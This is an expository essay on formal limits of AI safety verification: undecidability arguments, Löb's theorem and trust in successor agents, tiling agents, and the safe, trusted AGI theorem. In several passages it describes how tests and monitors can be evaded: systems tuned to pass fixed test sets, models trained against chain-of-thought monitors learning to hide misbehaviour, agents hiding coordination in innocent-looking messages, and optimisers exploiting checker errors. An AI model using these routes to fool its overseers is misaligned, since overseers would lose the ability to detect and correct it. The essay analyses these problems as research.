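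This objection does not make a universal checker possible. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable under the definition Alfonseca and colleagues use, which considers only outputs, and expects the same under the stricter definition. Fox also proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable. HaltHarm does not depend on Rice's theorem, because it reduces the halting problem directly to the question about harm. The same construction works for Fox's definition of containment. A machine that runs $T$ without exposing any secret, then prints a secret if $T$ stops, is contained if and only if $T$ never stops. A program that could always identify contained machines would therefore solve the halting problem.

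Fox's argument shows that a safety requirement can include conditions on how a system works as well as on what it outputs. Designers can choose conditions that are easy to check, such as a hardware-enforced limit on running time. A checker can then reject any system that doesn't meet the conditions, including some that would have behaved well.

### The order of the quantifiers

The argument owes much of its appeal to a change in the order of two phrases. The theorem shows that for every checker there is a program it gets wrong. The popular conclusion needs a program that every checker gets wrong. In symbols, with $V$ for a checker that always decides and $q$ for a program:

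$$\text{proved:}\quad \forall V\ \exists q\ \ (V \text{ is wrong about } q)$$

$$\text{needed:}\quad \exists q\ \forall V\ \ (V \text{ is wrong about } q)$$

Whole numbers show why the order matters. For every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. The gate that accepts everything and the gate that rejects everything show that, for checkers, the statement in the second line is false. Fox similarly points out that Rice's theorem rules out a machine that is right about every function, but not one that is right about a particular function.

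*The Alignment Trap* (2025) asserts a version of the stronger statement. Its theorem concerns any countable list of alignment techniques, each of which takes a policy (a rule for how a system acts) and returns a modified one. The theorem states that some policy $\pi^*$ keeps a positive alignment error $\varepsilon$ whichever technique $A_i$ one applies to it:

$$\forall i:\quad \varepsilon(A_i(\pi^*)) > 0.$$

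As stated, this fails if even one policy has zero error. A technique could discard whatever policy it receives and return that one, so $\pi^*$ would have no error. Such a technique may destroy everything useful about the original system. *The Alignment Trap* also considers techniques that must preserve capability, but there it argues that checking the result takes a lot of computation for a policy constructed to contain a hidden trap. This is a worst-case claim, with no estimate of how often ordinary training produces such traps.

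A limited version of the reversal does hold. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed collection of sound gates, each of which always reaches a decision. A combined gate that accepts an update if any of them accepts it is also sound and always decides, so by Theorem 1 of Moser and colleagues it rejects some good update. Every gate in the collection must therefore reject that update too. Adding more such gates will never let the laboratory accept every good update, but because the gates are sound, it won't accept bad ones.

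There are only finitely many programs below any given length, so a finite table exists that correctly marks each of them as safe or unsafe. Nobody could write that table for programs as large as modern AI systems, and undecidability implies that no single program can generate the tables for all lengths. For systems of bounded size, then, a correct checker exists, and the obstacle is the work of finding the answers it would contain.

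Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar observation about busy beavers, the machines with a given number of states that write the most symbols before stopping. They explain that undecidability does not prevent anyone from identifying the busy beaver for a particular number of states, but the method must become more complex without limit as that number grows. They infer that a superintelligence with a huge number of states would be even harder to inspect. But the number of states alone doesn't determine how hard a machine is to inspect. Some five-state machines had still not been fully analyzed when they wrote the paper, while a machine with a billion states is easy to understand if it only counts to a billion.

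### Whether safety survives the next update

Gumbau Mezquita offers the strongest recent version of the pessimistic argument and applies it directly to systems that modify themselves. The paper calls the impossibility "not an engineering hurdle" because every attempt to avoid the obstruction runs into it again. It argues that any system general enough to run every program and modify itself without restriction is too expressive for an algorithm to certify.

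The central theorem is that, for a fixed update rule, no algorithm can determine for every system whether the next step will leave that system's safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status rather than to safety itself.

Gumbau Mezquita draws from this the sweeping conclusion that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing. On this view, such a system is no longer general, so people must choose between generality and certified safety.

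A simple example refutes the claim. Suppose a system is safe if it answers every input, as in one of Gumbau Mezquita's own examples, and that all answers are whole numbers. The update rule begins by running the current system on input 0. If the answer is even, the successor adds 2 to each of the current system's answers. If it is odd, the successor never answers anything. This rule meets all the conditions of the theorem, since it makes some safe systems unsafe and does not change the behaviour of a system that never answers. If the first system answers 0 to everything, its successor answers 2 to everything, the next answers 4, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but every successor is provably safe because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number.

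The theorem still rules out an algorithm that can do this for every starting system, but a designer can choose a starting system and an update rule for which a proof is available. Gumbau Mezquita effectively concedes this when discussing shielding, in which a simple monitor limits what the system may do. If a laboratory restricts self-modification to a small set of permitted changes, the theorem may no longer apply, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. How much it loses is an engineering question that depends on which changes the laboratory permits and how useful the others would have been.

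### Evading a finite set of tests

Gumbau Mezquita also considers practical checks that fall short of proof. At each stage $t$, a checker examines the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs $O(t)$. The checker is faithful if it approves any system that behaves correctly on all of them. The universal evasion theorem shows that for every faithful checker there is a sequence of unsafe systems, one for each stage, all of which it approves. The construction extends the earlier example of the growing test set to any choice of $O(t)$. The system at stage $t$ behaves correctly on the inputs in $O(t)$ and wrongly on all others.

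This defeats a checker only if its test inputs are fixed in advance and it looks only at the answers. A checker that reads code could notice that the system contains a list of the test inputs. It could also prove facts about infinitely many inputs at once, as anyone can for a one-line program that always outputs 0. Gumbau Mezquita claims that a checker that finishes in finite time can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour, overlooking what a checker can learn from the code.

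Choosing the test inputs at random after the system is final would also defeat the construction, since a system that is wrong almost everywhere would fail almost at once. Random testing is much less likely to catch rare failures. A system that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 0.7% chance of passing 500 independent random tests, while one that fails on one input in a million has a 99.95% chance. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence against a rare but catastrophic failure, such as obeying an instruction to release a pathogen.

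Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one artificial general intelligence (AGI) supervise another would not solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor, in a sequence that never ends. But the theorem behind this argument assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself, under a rule that makes some safe systems unsafe. A laboratory could leave the supervisor unchanged. A fixed supervisor might still make mistakes, but its judgement would not drift between updates. It could also be much simpler than the system it supervises if its only job were to check proofs that the system supplied.

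Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an algorithm can check one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, and that the results do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that whether a deployed system ever falls into the gap is an empirical question, which no universal theorem can answer in advance. Someone who accepts all this can still believe that safe self-improvement is extremely difficult, but needs evidence about actual systems to support that belief.

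### Machines that always halt

De Melo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose getting around this limit by building alignment into the architecture. Designers can start from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned and combine them into an unlimited number of systems that are also provably aligned. The proposal also requires every system to stop after finitely many steps.

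Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. Given any program $T$, we can write a new program that, on input $n$, runs $T$ for $n$ steps, then prints a forbidden word if $T$ has halted and "fine" otherwise. The new program always halts. It prints the forbidden word on some input if and only if $T$ eventually halts, so deciding whether it is safe on all inputs would solve the halting problem. De Melo and colleagues therefore need either the proven operations or a limit on the inputs, in addition to the guarantee of halting.

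Gumbau Mezquita answers that limiting the problem to finite systems does not help either. The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. A logical sentence can describe a complete run of a program as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. Some finite grid fits the description if and only if the program stops. It follows that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that one can check a safety property on a given piece of finite hardware, but no algorithm can certify such properties across all possible finite hardware.

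Again, the theorem rules out a single method that decides every sentence, but designers need to prove only one. Many sentences about all finite structures have easy proofs. For example, every finite, nonempty queue has a last person. Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not prevent de Melo and colleagues from proving a safety property for the particular family of machines they build, only from deciding every safety property someone might propose.

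Gumbau Mezquita also answers that checking even a single finite system can require an impractical search in the worst case. The paper's example is chess, which has about $10^{44}$ positions, too many for any computer to examine. This is a serious objection to exhaustive checking, but it carries less weight against the proposal of de Melo and colleagues, who want to assemble systems from parts with known proofs so that nobody has to search every possible state.

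### Guarantees that remain attainable

The central result of *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) is that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at the same time, although checkers can have any two of these properties. Tractable here means that the checker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal distinguishes systems that can run any program, to which Rice's theorem applies, from deployed language models, which strictly speaking cannot, because they have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can process at once) and finite numerical precision. The relevant obstacle for these models is NP-hardness, which means that, under a widely believed assumption, no method can solve every case quickly. NP-hardness describes the worst case, however, and many individual cases may be easy. A model with access to files and a programming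 environment is less limited, because it can use them as extra memory.

The second half of the trilemma rests on a statistical argument that is weaker than it first appears. Agarwal's example is a system with a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs greater than $\theta$ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. An aligned system with $\theta = 0.04$ and a misaligned one with $\theta = 0.06$ behave differently only on inputs between those two values, so a checker that never tests an input in that range cannot tell them apart.

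A sensible checker would test 0.05, and that one test distinguishes the two systems. A checker that can read $\theta$ doesn't need to run any tests. Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, but the proof assumes it can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The argument therefore limits only checkers that treat a system as a black box. A fast checker might still learn enough from a system's internal workings, although understanding billions of weights is much harder than reading one number.

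Agarwal describes what each compromise preserves:

| What the checker gives up | What it can still provide | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact answers for certain mathematical specifications of bounded networks | Running time can grow exponentially |
| Completeness | Proof that the system meets its specification on every input in a chosen region | No guarantee outside the region |
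| Soundness | An estimate that the chance of approving a misaligned system is below some limit | The estimate depends on a measure that may not capture alignment |

Current evaluations of language models, including benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), belong in the last row. Agarwal advises that any safety claim should state which property it gives up and what the remaining guarantee does and does not cover.

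A small experiment shows how a sound checker behaves when its method is too crude. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method that calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the output certified areas covering up to 49% of the region. It gave no verdict once the area reached 64%, and its lower bound for the whole region was only 0.0002. It never issued a false certificate. But the experiment tested one fast method on one tiny network, and the network was 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may actually fall below 0.5 somewhere in the region. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the shortfall a better method could recover.

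Impossibility results and guarantees can also coexist when they concern different specifications. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers accepted for a 2026 conference. One argues that aligning a system to "all human values" is intractable. The other gives guarantees for corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. It bounds the probability that errors in learning and planning cause a failure. Corrigibility is a much narrower goal than alignment to all human values, so the intractability result does not rule it out.

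### Optimisation against the checker

The reply that designers study programs they have chosen works best if they choose programs they can understand. AI developers mostly don't do this. Instead, they train a network until it performs well, and the resulting weights are not organized to make proofs easy. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that "we would be toast" if we had to control a highly intelligent machine that arrived as a black box, but argues that fortunately this is not our task. Fox worries that modern systems are becoming so opaque that they might as well have arrived from outer space.

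*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the pessimistic case more carefully than the four-step argument. It accepts that hardness results do not make every restricted system difficult to verify. It argues that they limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, and that the practical alternatives have their own weaknesses. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, can reveal hidden misbehaviour, but training the model against such a monitor can encourage it to conceal the misbehaviour. Agents can also hide their coordination in innocent-looking messages.

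The defenders' best reply is that a checker's mistakes may be rare among programs in general but common among those an optimiser finds, because the optimiser searches for whatever the checker accepts. Suppose that out of every 1,000 candidates, one is a real improvement, one is a bad update that the checker wrongly accepts, and 998 are bad updates that it rejects. The checker classifies 99.9% of the candidates correctly, yet half of the updates it accepts are bad. If the search learns from accepted updates, and the bad ones are easier to find, it could come to produce nine of them for every real improvement. Then 90% of accepted updates would be bad, even though the checker hasn't changed.

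*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a related reason to distrust average scores. Safety research has to establish what a system cannot be made to do, even by people trying to make it misbehave. If a system passes 99.9% of its tests, the 0.1% it failed are more informative than the score. CSER observes that engineers routinely predict some consequences of running a program, but this does not meet the standard, because a safety case also has to cover the consequences nobody thought to predict.

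The reply is persuasive, but mostly because of premises that do not follow from undecidability. First, the search must be able to reach the cases that the checker misses. Theorem 1 proves that a self-referring candidate exists, which is no evidence that training would produce one. Second, something must lead the search towards the missed cases, for example because they score higher than honest solutions or are easier to find. Third, the errors must be harmful approvals, whereas the theorem would also hold if the checker's only errors were harmless rejections. Fourth, the laboratory's other safeguards must miss the same cases.

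These premises can all be true even when every question is decidable. A multiple-choice exam can be marked perfectly with an answer key, but a student who has stolen the key can get full marks without learning the subject. Real checkers have limited time, incomplete specifications and imperfect measures of quality, so an optimiser could exploit them even if someone had solved the halting problem. The theorem adds that no amount of repair will give a laboratory a checker that is free of errors across programs of every size.

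How strongly the argument applies therefore depends on how developers use their checks. A monitor that only raises alarms puts less pressure on a model to deceive it than one whose verdicts determine the model's reward. But keeping a monitor out of training does not remove the pressure entirely. If a laboratory trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one that triggers the fewest alarms, it is still selecting for whatever the monitor fails to detect.

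## Löb's theorem and an agent's trust in its successor

A self-improving system may have to judge its successor as well as build it. If it judges by proof, it can avoid much of the trouble with undecidability by proposing only successors it knows how to reason about. But a successor worth building will reason for itself about situations its predecessor never considered, so the predecessor must decide whether to rely on conclusions it hasn't seen. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that rules out the most natural way to decide this.

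### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Löb's theorem concerns formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A theory $T$ that contains Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, because each proof is a finite text that a number can encode. We write $T \vdash P$ when $T$ proves $P$, and $\Box P$ for the statement in $T$'s language that $T$ proves $P$.

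Anyone who relies on $T$ believes that whatever it proves is true, so one might expect $T$ to prove $\Box P \to P$ for every statement $P$. Löb showed that $T$ proves this only for statements that it already proves outright:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

Let $P$ be the false statement $0 = 1$. Then $\Box P \to P$ amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. If $T$ proved this claim, it would also prove $0 = 1$. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931.

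The proof uses three properties of provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If $T$ proves $A$, it also proves $\Box A$. $T$ proves that if $A \to B$ and $A$ are provable, so is $B$. $T$ also proves that anything provable is provably provable. The proof also needs a self-referential sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi \to P$. Logicians construct it by the same diagonal method that produces a program containing its own text. The proof then assumes that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$.

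1. Working inside $T$, suppose that $\psi$ is provable. Then $\Box\psi \to P$ is provable, because it is equivalent to $\psi$, and $\Box\psi$ is provable too. Together they make $P$ provable. So $T \vdash \Box\psi \to \Box P$.
2. Combining this with the assumption gives $T \vdash \Box\psi \to P$.
3. But $\Box\psi \to P$ is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T \vdash \psi$.
4. Since $T$ proves $\psi$, it proves $\Box\psi$, and step 2 then gives $T \vdash P$.

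The same conditions hold in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. Several of these logics include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true ($\Box P \to P$ for every $P$). If we add self-referential sentences to such a logic, the four steps prove every statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two replacement logics that avoid this.

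### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a draft paper they announced in 2013. A tiling agent approves building agents that are very similar to itself and have similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Imagine a program that runs a dam. It reasons in $T$, and it moves a gate only after proving that the movement is safe, meaning that it will never lead to an overflow. The program is considering whether to hand over to a faster successor that reasons in the same theory and follows the same rule. The argument for handing over seems obvious:

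1. The successor will take an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The program can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step requires $\Box P \to P$, where $P$ is the statement that a particular action is safe. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions that it proves safe. If $T$ proved it for all actions, $T$ would prove that every action is safe, including the ones that cause a flood.

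The Löbian obstacle is that an agent acting only on proofs in its own theory, such as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, cannot approve a successor merely because the successor will also act only on proofs in that theory.

The agent could instead check the successor's possible actions one by one. With 1,000 water levels and two gate positions, there are only 2,000 cases. But this doesn't work if the successor will devise strategies that its predecessor could not have thought of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want a theory of self-improvement to satisfy what they call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

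The obstacle blocks only one way to approve a successor. Suppose the dam has a mechanical spillway that opens whenever the water reaches 90% of capacity, and the successor cannot alter it. If the spillway can carry more water than the river ever brings, the program can prove that the dam will not overflow no matter how the successor reasons. That proof relies on facts about the spillway and does not use the claim that $T$ is reliable.

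### One axiom per generation

A simple way round the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory than its predecessor. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and form each further theory by adding an axiom stating that the one below it is consistent:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + \mathrm{Con}(T_k).$$

An axiom about consistency is enough for safety statements, even though a consistent theory can still prove false things. Safety statements here are statements that a system will never reach a harmful state, provided a computer can calculate the state at each moment.

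Suppose $T_k$ proves that the dam never overflows, but it does overflow after 5,000 hours. $T_k$ can carry out any finite calculation, so it can also prove that the dam overflows by calculating the first 5,000 hours. $T_k$ would then be inconsistent. $T_{k+1}$ has an axiom that rules out this inconsistency, so for every safety statement $S$ it proves that if $T_k$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true.

An agent that reasons in $T_3$ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in $T_2$. That successor can approve one in $T_1$, which can approve one in $T_0$. The agent in $T_0$ cannot approve a successor in this way. In general, $k$ added axioms allow $k$ generations of successors.

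Since $k$ can be any finite number, the method covers any finite number of generations. It also takes little work to set up, because a few lines of code can describe a billion axioms of this kind. At one new successor a minute, a billion generations would last about 1,900 years. If a laboratory could not approve its next thousand systems by proof, the Löbian obstacle would not be the reason.

Researchers were still dissatisfied, partly because the designer has to set the number of generations in advance. Starting from a theory that contains all the $T_k$ would let the first agent choose the number, but each new generation would still leave fewer remaining. Each successor also reasons from fewer axioms than its predecessor, even if it is better in every other respect, and nothing about running a dam explains why improvement should require this.

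The remedy also covers only safety statements. If the goal is for something to happen eventually, such as filling a reservoir, consistency is not enough. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is added. But the new theory proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually succeed, which is false. Goals of this kind therefore need a stronger axiom at each level.

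The main complaint about using a countdown of axioms was theoretical. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to know how a rational agent could endorse reasoning as strong as its own, and the countdown avoids that question. In their abstract, they accept that technical methods can get around the obstacle but describe the underlying puzzles as only partly resolved.

### Keeping the successor as strong as its predecessor

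*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a chosen level. In the better-known construction, parametric polymorphism, every agent uses the same theory. The theory has an extra symbol, $\kappa$, for an unspecified whole number, and extra axioms stating that if $\kappa$ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about $\kappa$, then that statement is true of $\kappa - 1$.

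An agent of this kind acts only if it can prove that the next $\kappa$ steps will be safe. Suppose its successor takes over after one step and follows the same rule. The successor will act only if it can prove that a further $\kappa$ steps are safe, and from such a proof the first agent can infer that a further $\kappa - 1$ steps are safe. Adding the step before the handover gives the $\kappa$ safe steps that the first agent needed to prove.

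The theory is correct whatever whole number $\kappa$ stands for, by induction. If $\kappa$ is 0, the extra axioms have no effect. If the theory is correct when $\kappa = n$, then anything it proves about $\kappa$ is true of $n$, which is what the extra axioms require when $\kappa = n + 1$.

An outsider can see that a proof of $\kappa$ safe steps guarantees any number of safe steps. The agents give up the ability to draw this conclusion themselves, because they cannot prove even that $\kappa$ is greater than 0.

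Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took a different approach in 2015, using a theorem prover for higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties and functions as well as objects. They built a model of the logic inside the logic itself and used it to derive the principle that whatever the logic proves is true. This required them to assume that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so big that standard set theory cannot prove its existence. Extending the method to a series of successors takes an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions. The method runs on real software, but anyone who relies on its approvals has to accept axioms far stronger than running a dam seems to need.

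*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to decide whether to accept particular conclusions, not whether to approve everything the second agent might do. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. How much the machine loses depends on which of the forbidden changes it would have found useful.

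Another possibility is to give up certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz described an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. If its probability for $P$ lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, it is certain of that. The agent can assign a probability of exactly one half to a sentence equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is below one half" without paradox, because it knows its own probabilities to any degree of precision but never exactly. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a practical way to compute them.

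Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does provide an algorithm. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market on mathematical statements, and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Roughly speaking, an agent that uses it comes to trust its own future beliefs. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, so the agent's beliefs may be poor at any given moment, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

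### Why finite resources are not enough

A real agent can search for proofs only up to some maximum length. If it trusts only proofs of up to $k$ characters, it can always establish that any statement with such a proof is true by checking whether any text of that length or less proves the statement. If it finds a proof, the statement is true, and if it doesn't, there is no proof to trust. This avoids the obstacle, but it requires the agent to do its successor's search in advance, and the number of texts to check grows exponentially with $k$.

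An agent can avoid this search only with a single argument that covers all large limits. Andrew Critch proved in 2016 that a version of Löb's theorem applies to such arguments. Let $p(k)$ be a statement that depends on a number $k$, and let $f(k)$ be a limit on proof length that grows faster than the logarithm of $k$. Suppose that $T$ proves, for every sufficiently large $k$, that if $p(k)$ has a proof no longer than $f(k)$, then $p(k)$ is true. Then $T$ proves $p(k)$ for every sufficiently large $k$. Limits on memory and time therefore do not by themselves allow an agent to trust its successor's proofs with little computation.

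Löb's theorem prevents an agent from vouching for its own reasoning, but Critch used a bounded version of it to show how two programs can rely on each other to cooperate. The programs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each has an incentive to defect. Each program searches for a short proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The bounded theorem implies that both programs will find such a proof if the search limit is large enough.

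### Tiling without proofs

A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives the first tiling results for a family of agents that maximise expected utility instead of demanding proofs. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper defines one agent as trusting another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance.

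The agents that Demski and colleagues study follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in, rather than the action that seems best given everything it now knows. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with a response to every possible observation. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, no self-modifying policy can be better than a policy that behaves the same way without the modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues admit that this is not very satisfying. The agent has made every decision in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust anyone's later reasoning.

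A more realistic version decides what to do in each situation separately, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red button and a green one, forgets its choice, learns that this is the second round, and chooses again. It gets \$10 if it picks green both times, \$5 if it picks red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to pick red in the other round, red looks better in this one. An agent that could get stuck choosing red in this way would have reason to rewrite itself.

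Demski and colleagues prove a tiling theorem for this second kind of agent by assuming that there are no such traps. Their other assumptions include that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent expects "whatever option I turn out to find best" to be worth at least as much as the option that really is best by its own judgment. They compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They present their theorems as mathematical sketches, and expect even the improved versions they have in mind to be "woefully unrealistic".

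They also cannot simply replace the idealised probabilities with those of logical induction. An updateless agent acts on the commitments it would have made at the start, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might solve this, but have not yet proved a tiling theorem that uses them.

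A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption about the value of future choices and shows that if the agent underestimates that value by at most $\varepsilon$, it will prefer a self-modification to its best alternative by at most $\varepsilon$. It then argues that, under further conditions, an agent that learns from repeated rewards will reduce the average size of this error to zero.

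An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making serious errors, for example at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. This matters more for self-modification than for most decisions, because a single change may be irreversible. Demski and colleagues also argue that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, since it will never have seen all the consequences.

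### A gap in the theory and a claim about safety

None of these researchers concludes that self-improvement cannot be safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff identified a gap in the theory of how an agent should reason about agents like itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) places the tiling problem within the larger problem of robust delegation, in which an agent designs a successor more intelligent than itself and wants it to keep pursuing the original goals. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* called the practical benefit of working on the Löb problem "neither obvious nor certain", reasoning that people who can build AI might solve it along the way.

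Critics of this research doubted that the obstacle would arise in practice. They argued that an AI system can choose successors that are easy to analyse, and that engineers already prove useful facts about complicated programs by studying what each part does. Defenders replied that this works for the next successor but not for the millionth, because the first system cannot study a design that will depend on principles nobody has yet discovered. It can only argue in general terms that each version builds only safe versions, and Löb's theorem applies to that general argument.

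The defenders are right about what a guarantee given once, at the beginning, would require. But a laboratory may not need one if it examines each generation separately, with whatever tools and people it has by then. The critics' position is weaker if the system changes too quickly for anyone to examine each generation, or if the designs become too complicated to analyse.

Summaries of the obstacle often overstate it. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a careful note in most respects, states that a self-improving AI that wants to verify its improvements "cannot do so via internal proof". This is too broad, because the program that runs the dam can prove that a new routine gives the same answers as the old one in half the time, or that the spillway will prevent an overflow. It just cannot use the general reliability of its own theory as a premise. If the broader claim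 were true, it would be easy to conclude that no system can improve itself safely.

The same note points out that a language model is not a formal theory, so it has no axioms to check for consistency. Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to it only insofar as it works as a theorem prover, and current alignment research does not rely on systems proving their own reliability.

Laboratories approve successors mainly by testing them. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because a test result is not a proof and does not depend on assuming that whatever a theory proves is true. Testing provides weaker assurance than the tiling researchers hoped for, since the laboratory still has to rely on decisions it hasn't seen. But the laboratory can gather more evidence about those decisions by testing the system in more situations or watching what it does after release.

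A similar obstacle arises when a model reviews a successor trained in much the same way. If both share a blind spot, the reviewer's confidence in its judgement is no reason to believe its verdict. Löb's theorem provides no estimate of how large this problem is, but a laboratory can measure how often the two models make the same mistakes, for instance by planting known bugs, and it can add a different kind of reviewer.

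A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with the tiling research, thinks the obstacle matters for a system that rewrites itself completely on the way to superintelligence. The commenter would prefer work that assumes a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. If that fixed part approves the changes, it never has to approve its own replacement, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

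### A safe and trusted system that cannot be an AGI

A more recent theorem is easier to mistake for a verdict on AI safety, because its original statement uses the words "safe", "trusted" and "AGI". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be all three. They give each word a strict definition:

- A system is **safe** if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
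- A system is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an **AGI** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a particular problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts. For any AI system $A$ that always answers when asked whether a program halts, we can write a program $G$ that asks $A$ whether $G$ itself halts. $G$ then loops forever if $A$ answers "yes" and halts at once if $A$ gives any other answer.

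As in Turing's proof, both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. A safe $A$ must therefore answer "don't know", and $G$ then halts. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is safe can follow this argument and conclude that $G$ halts. People can thus solve a problem that $A$ cannot, so $A$ is not an AGI as defined. A more elaborate version of $G$ handles systems that answer at random or sometimes fail to answer.

The people's argument is only a few lines long, but $A$ cannot use it because it assumes that $A$ is safe. If $A$ relied on that assumption and announced that $G$ halts, $G$ would loop and the assumption would be false. As with Löb's theorem, others can assume that a reasoner is reliable where the reasoner itself cannot.

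The people can therefore work out that $G$ halts because they have an extra premise about $A$, not because they have special insight. A second AI system with the same premise could also work this out, although someone could then write another program to defeat that system. In the version of *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* published at the FORC conference in 2026, Panigrahy and Sharan make a similar point about retraining $A$ to solve $G$. They also distinguish their result from J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorem shows that human minds are superior to machines.

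A person could be in the same position as $A$. If a program asks Alice whether it will halt and then does the opposite of what she predicts, she cannot correctly answer "yes", but a friend who is sure that she never makes false claims can work out that the program will halt. Nobody would conclude that Alice lacks human-level intelligence or is untrustworthy. The friend's argument depends on Alice never making false claims. If she carelessly answers "yes", the program loops and the friend is wrong.

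Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem in several directions. In one version, a program runs $A$ to check whether the program itself is harmless, and enters a harmful state only if $A$ answers yes. Provided $A$ does nothing harmful while answering, the program is harmless whenever $A$ is accurate, but $A$ can never confirm that the program is harmless. In another version, which resembles Pérez-Acle's time-limited result, $A$ cannot settle whether a certain program halts within $T$ steps without running for almost $T$ steps itself, but people who trust $A$ can quickly prove that the program won't halt in that time.

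They also consider systems that may make mistakes as long as they are roughly calibrated. If such a system answers "halts" with some probability, the program must actually halt with a probability within 0.25 of that figure. The first probability is how often the system gives that answer, not a confidence level it reports. Their program asks the system the same question many times to estimate how often it answers "halts". It then loops if the answer comes up more than half the time and halts if it comes up less often. Any positive probability of answering "halts" is more than 0.25 away from the actual probability of halting, so the system must always abstain, even though the program halts at least 99% of the time.

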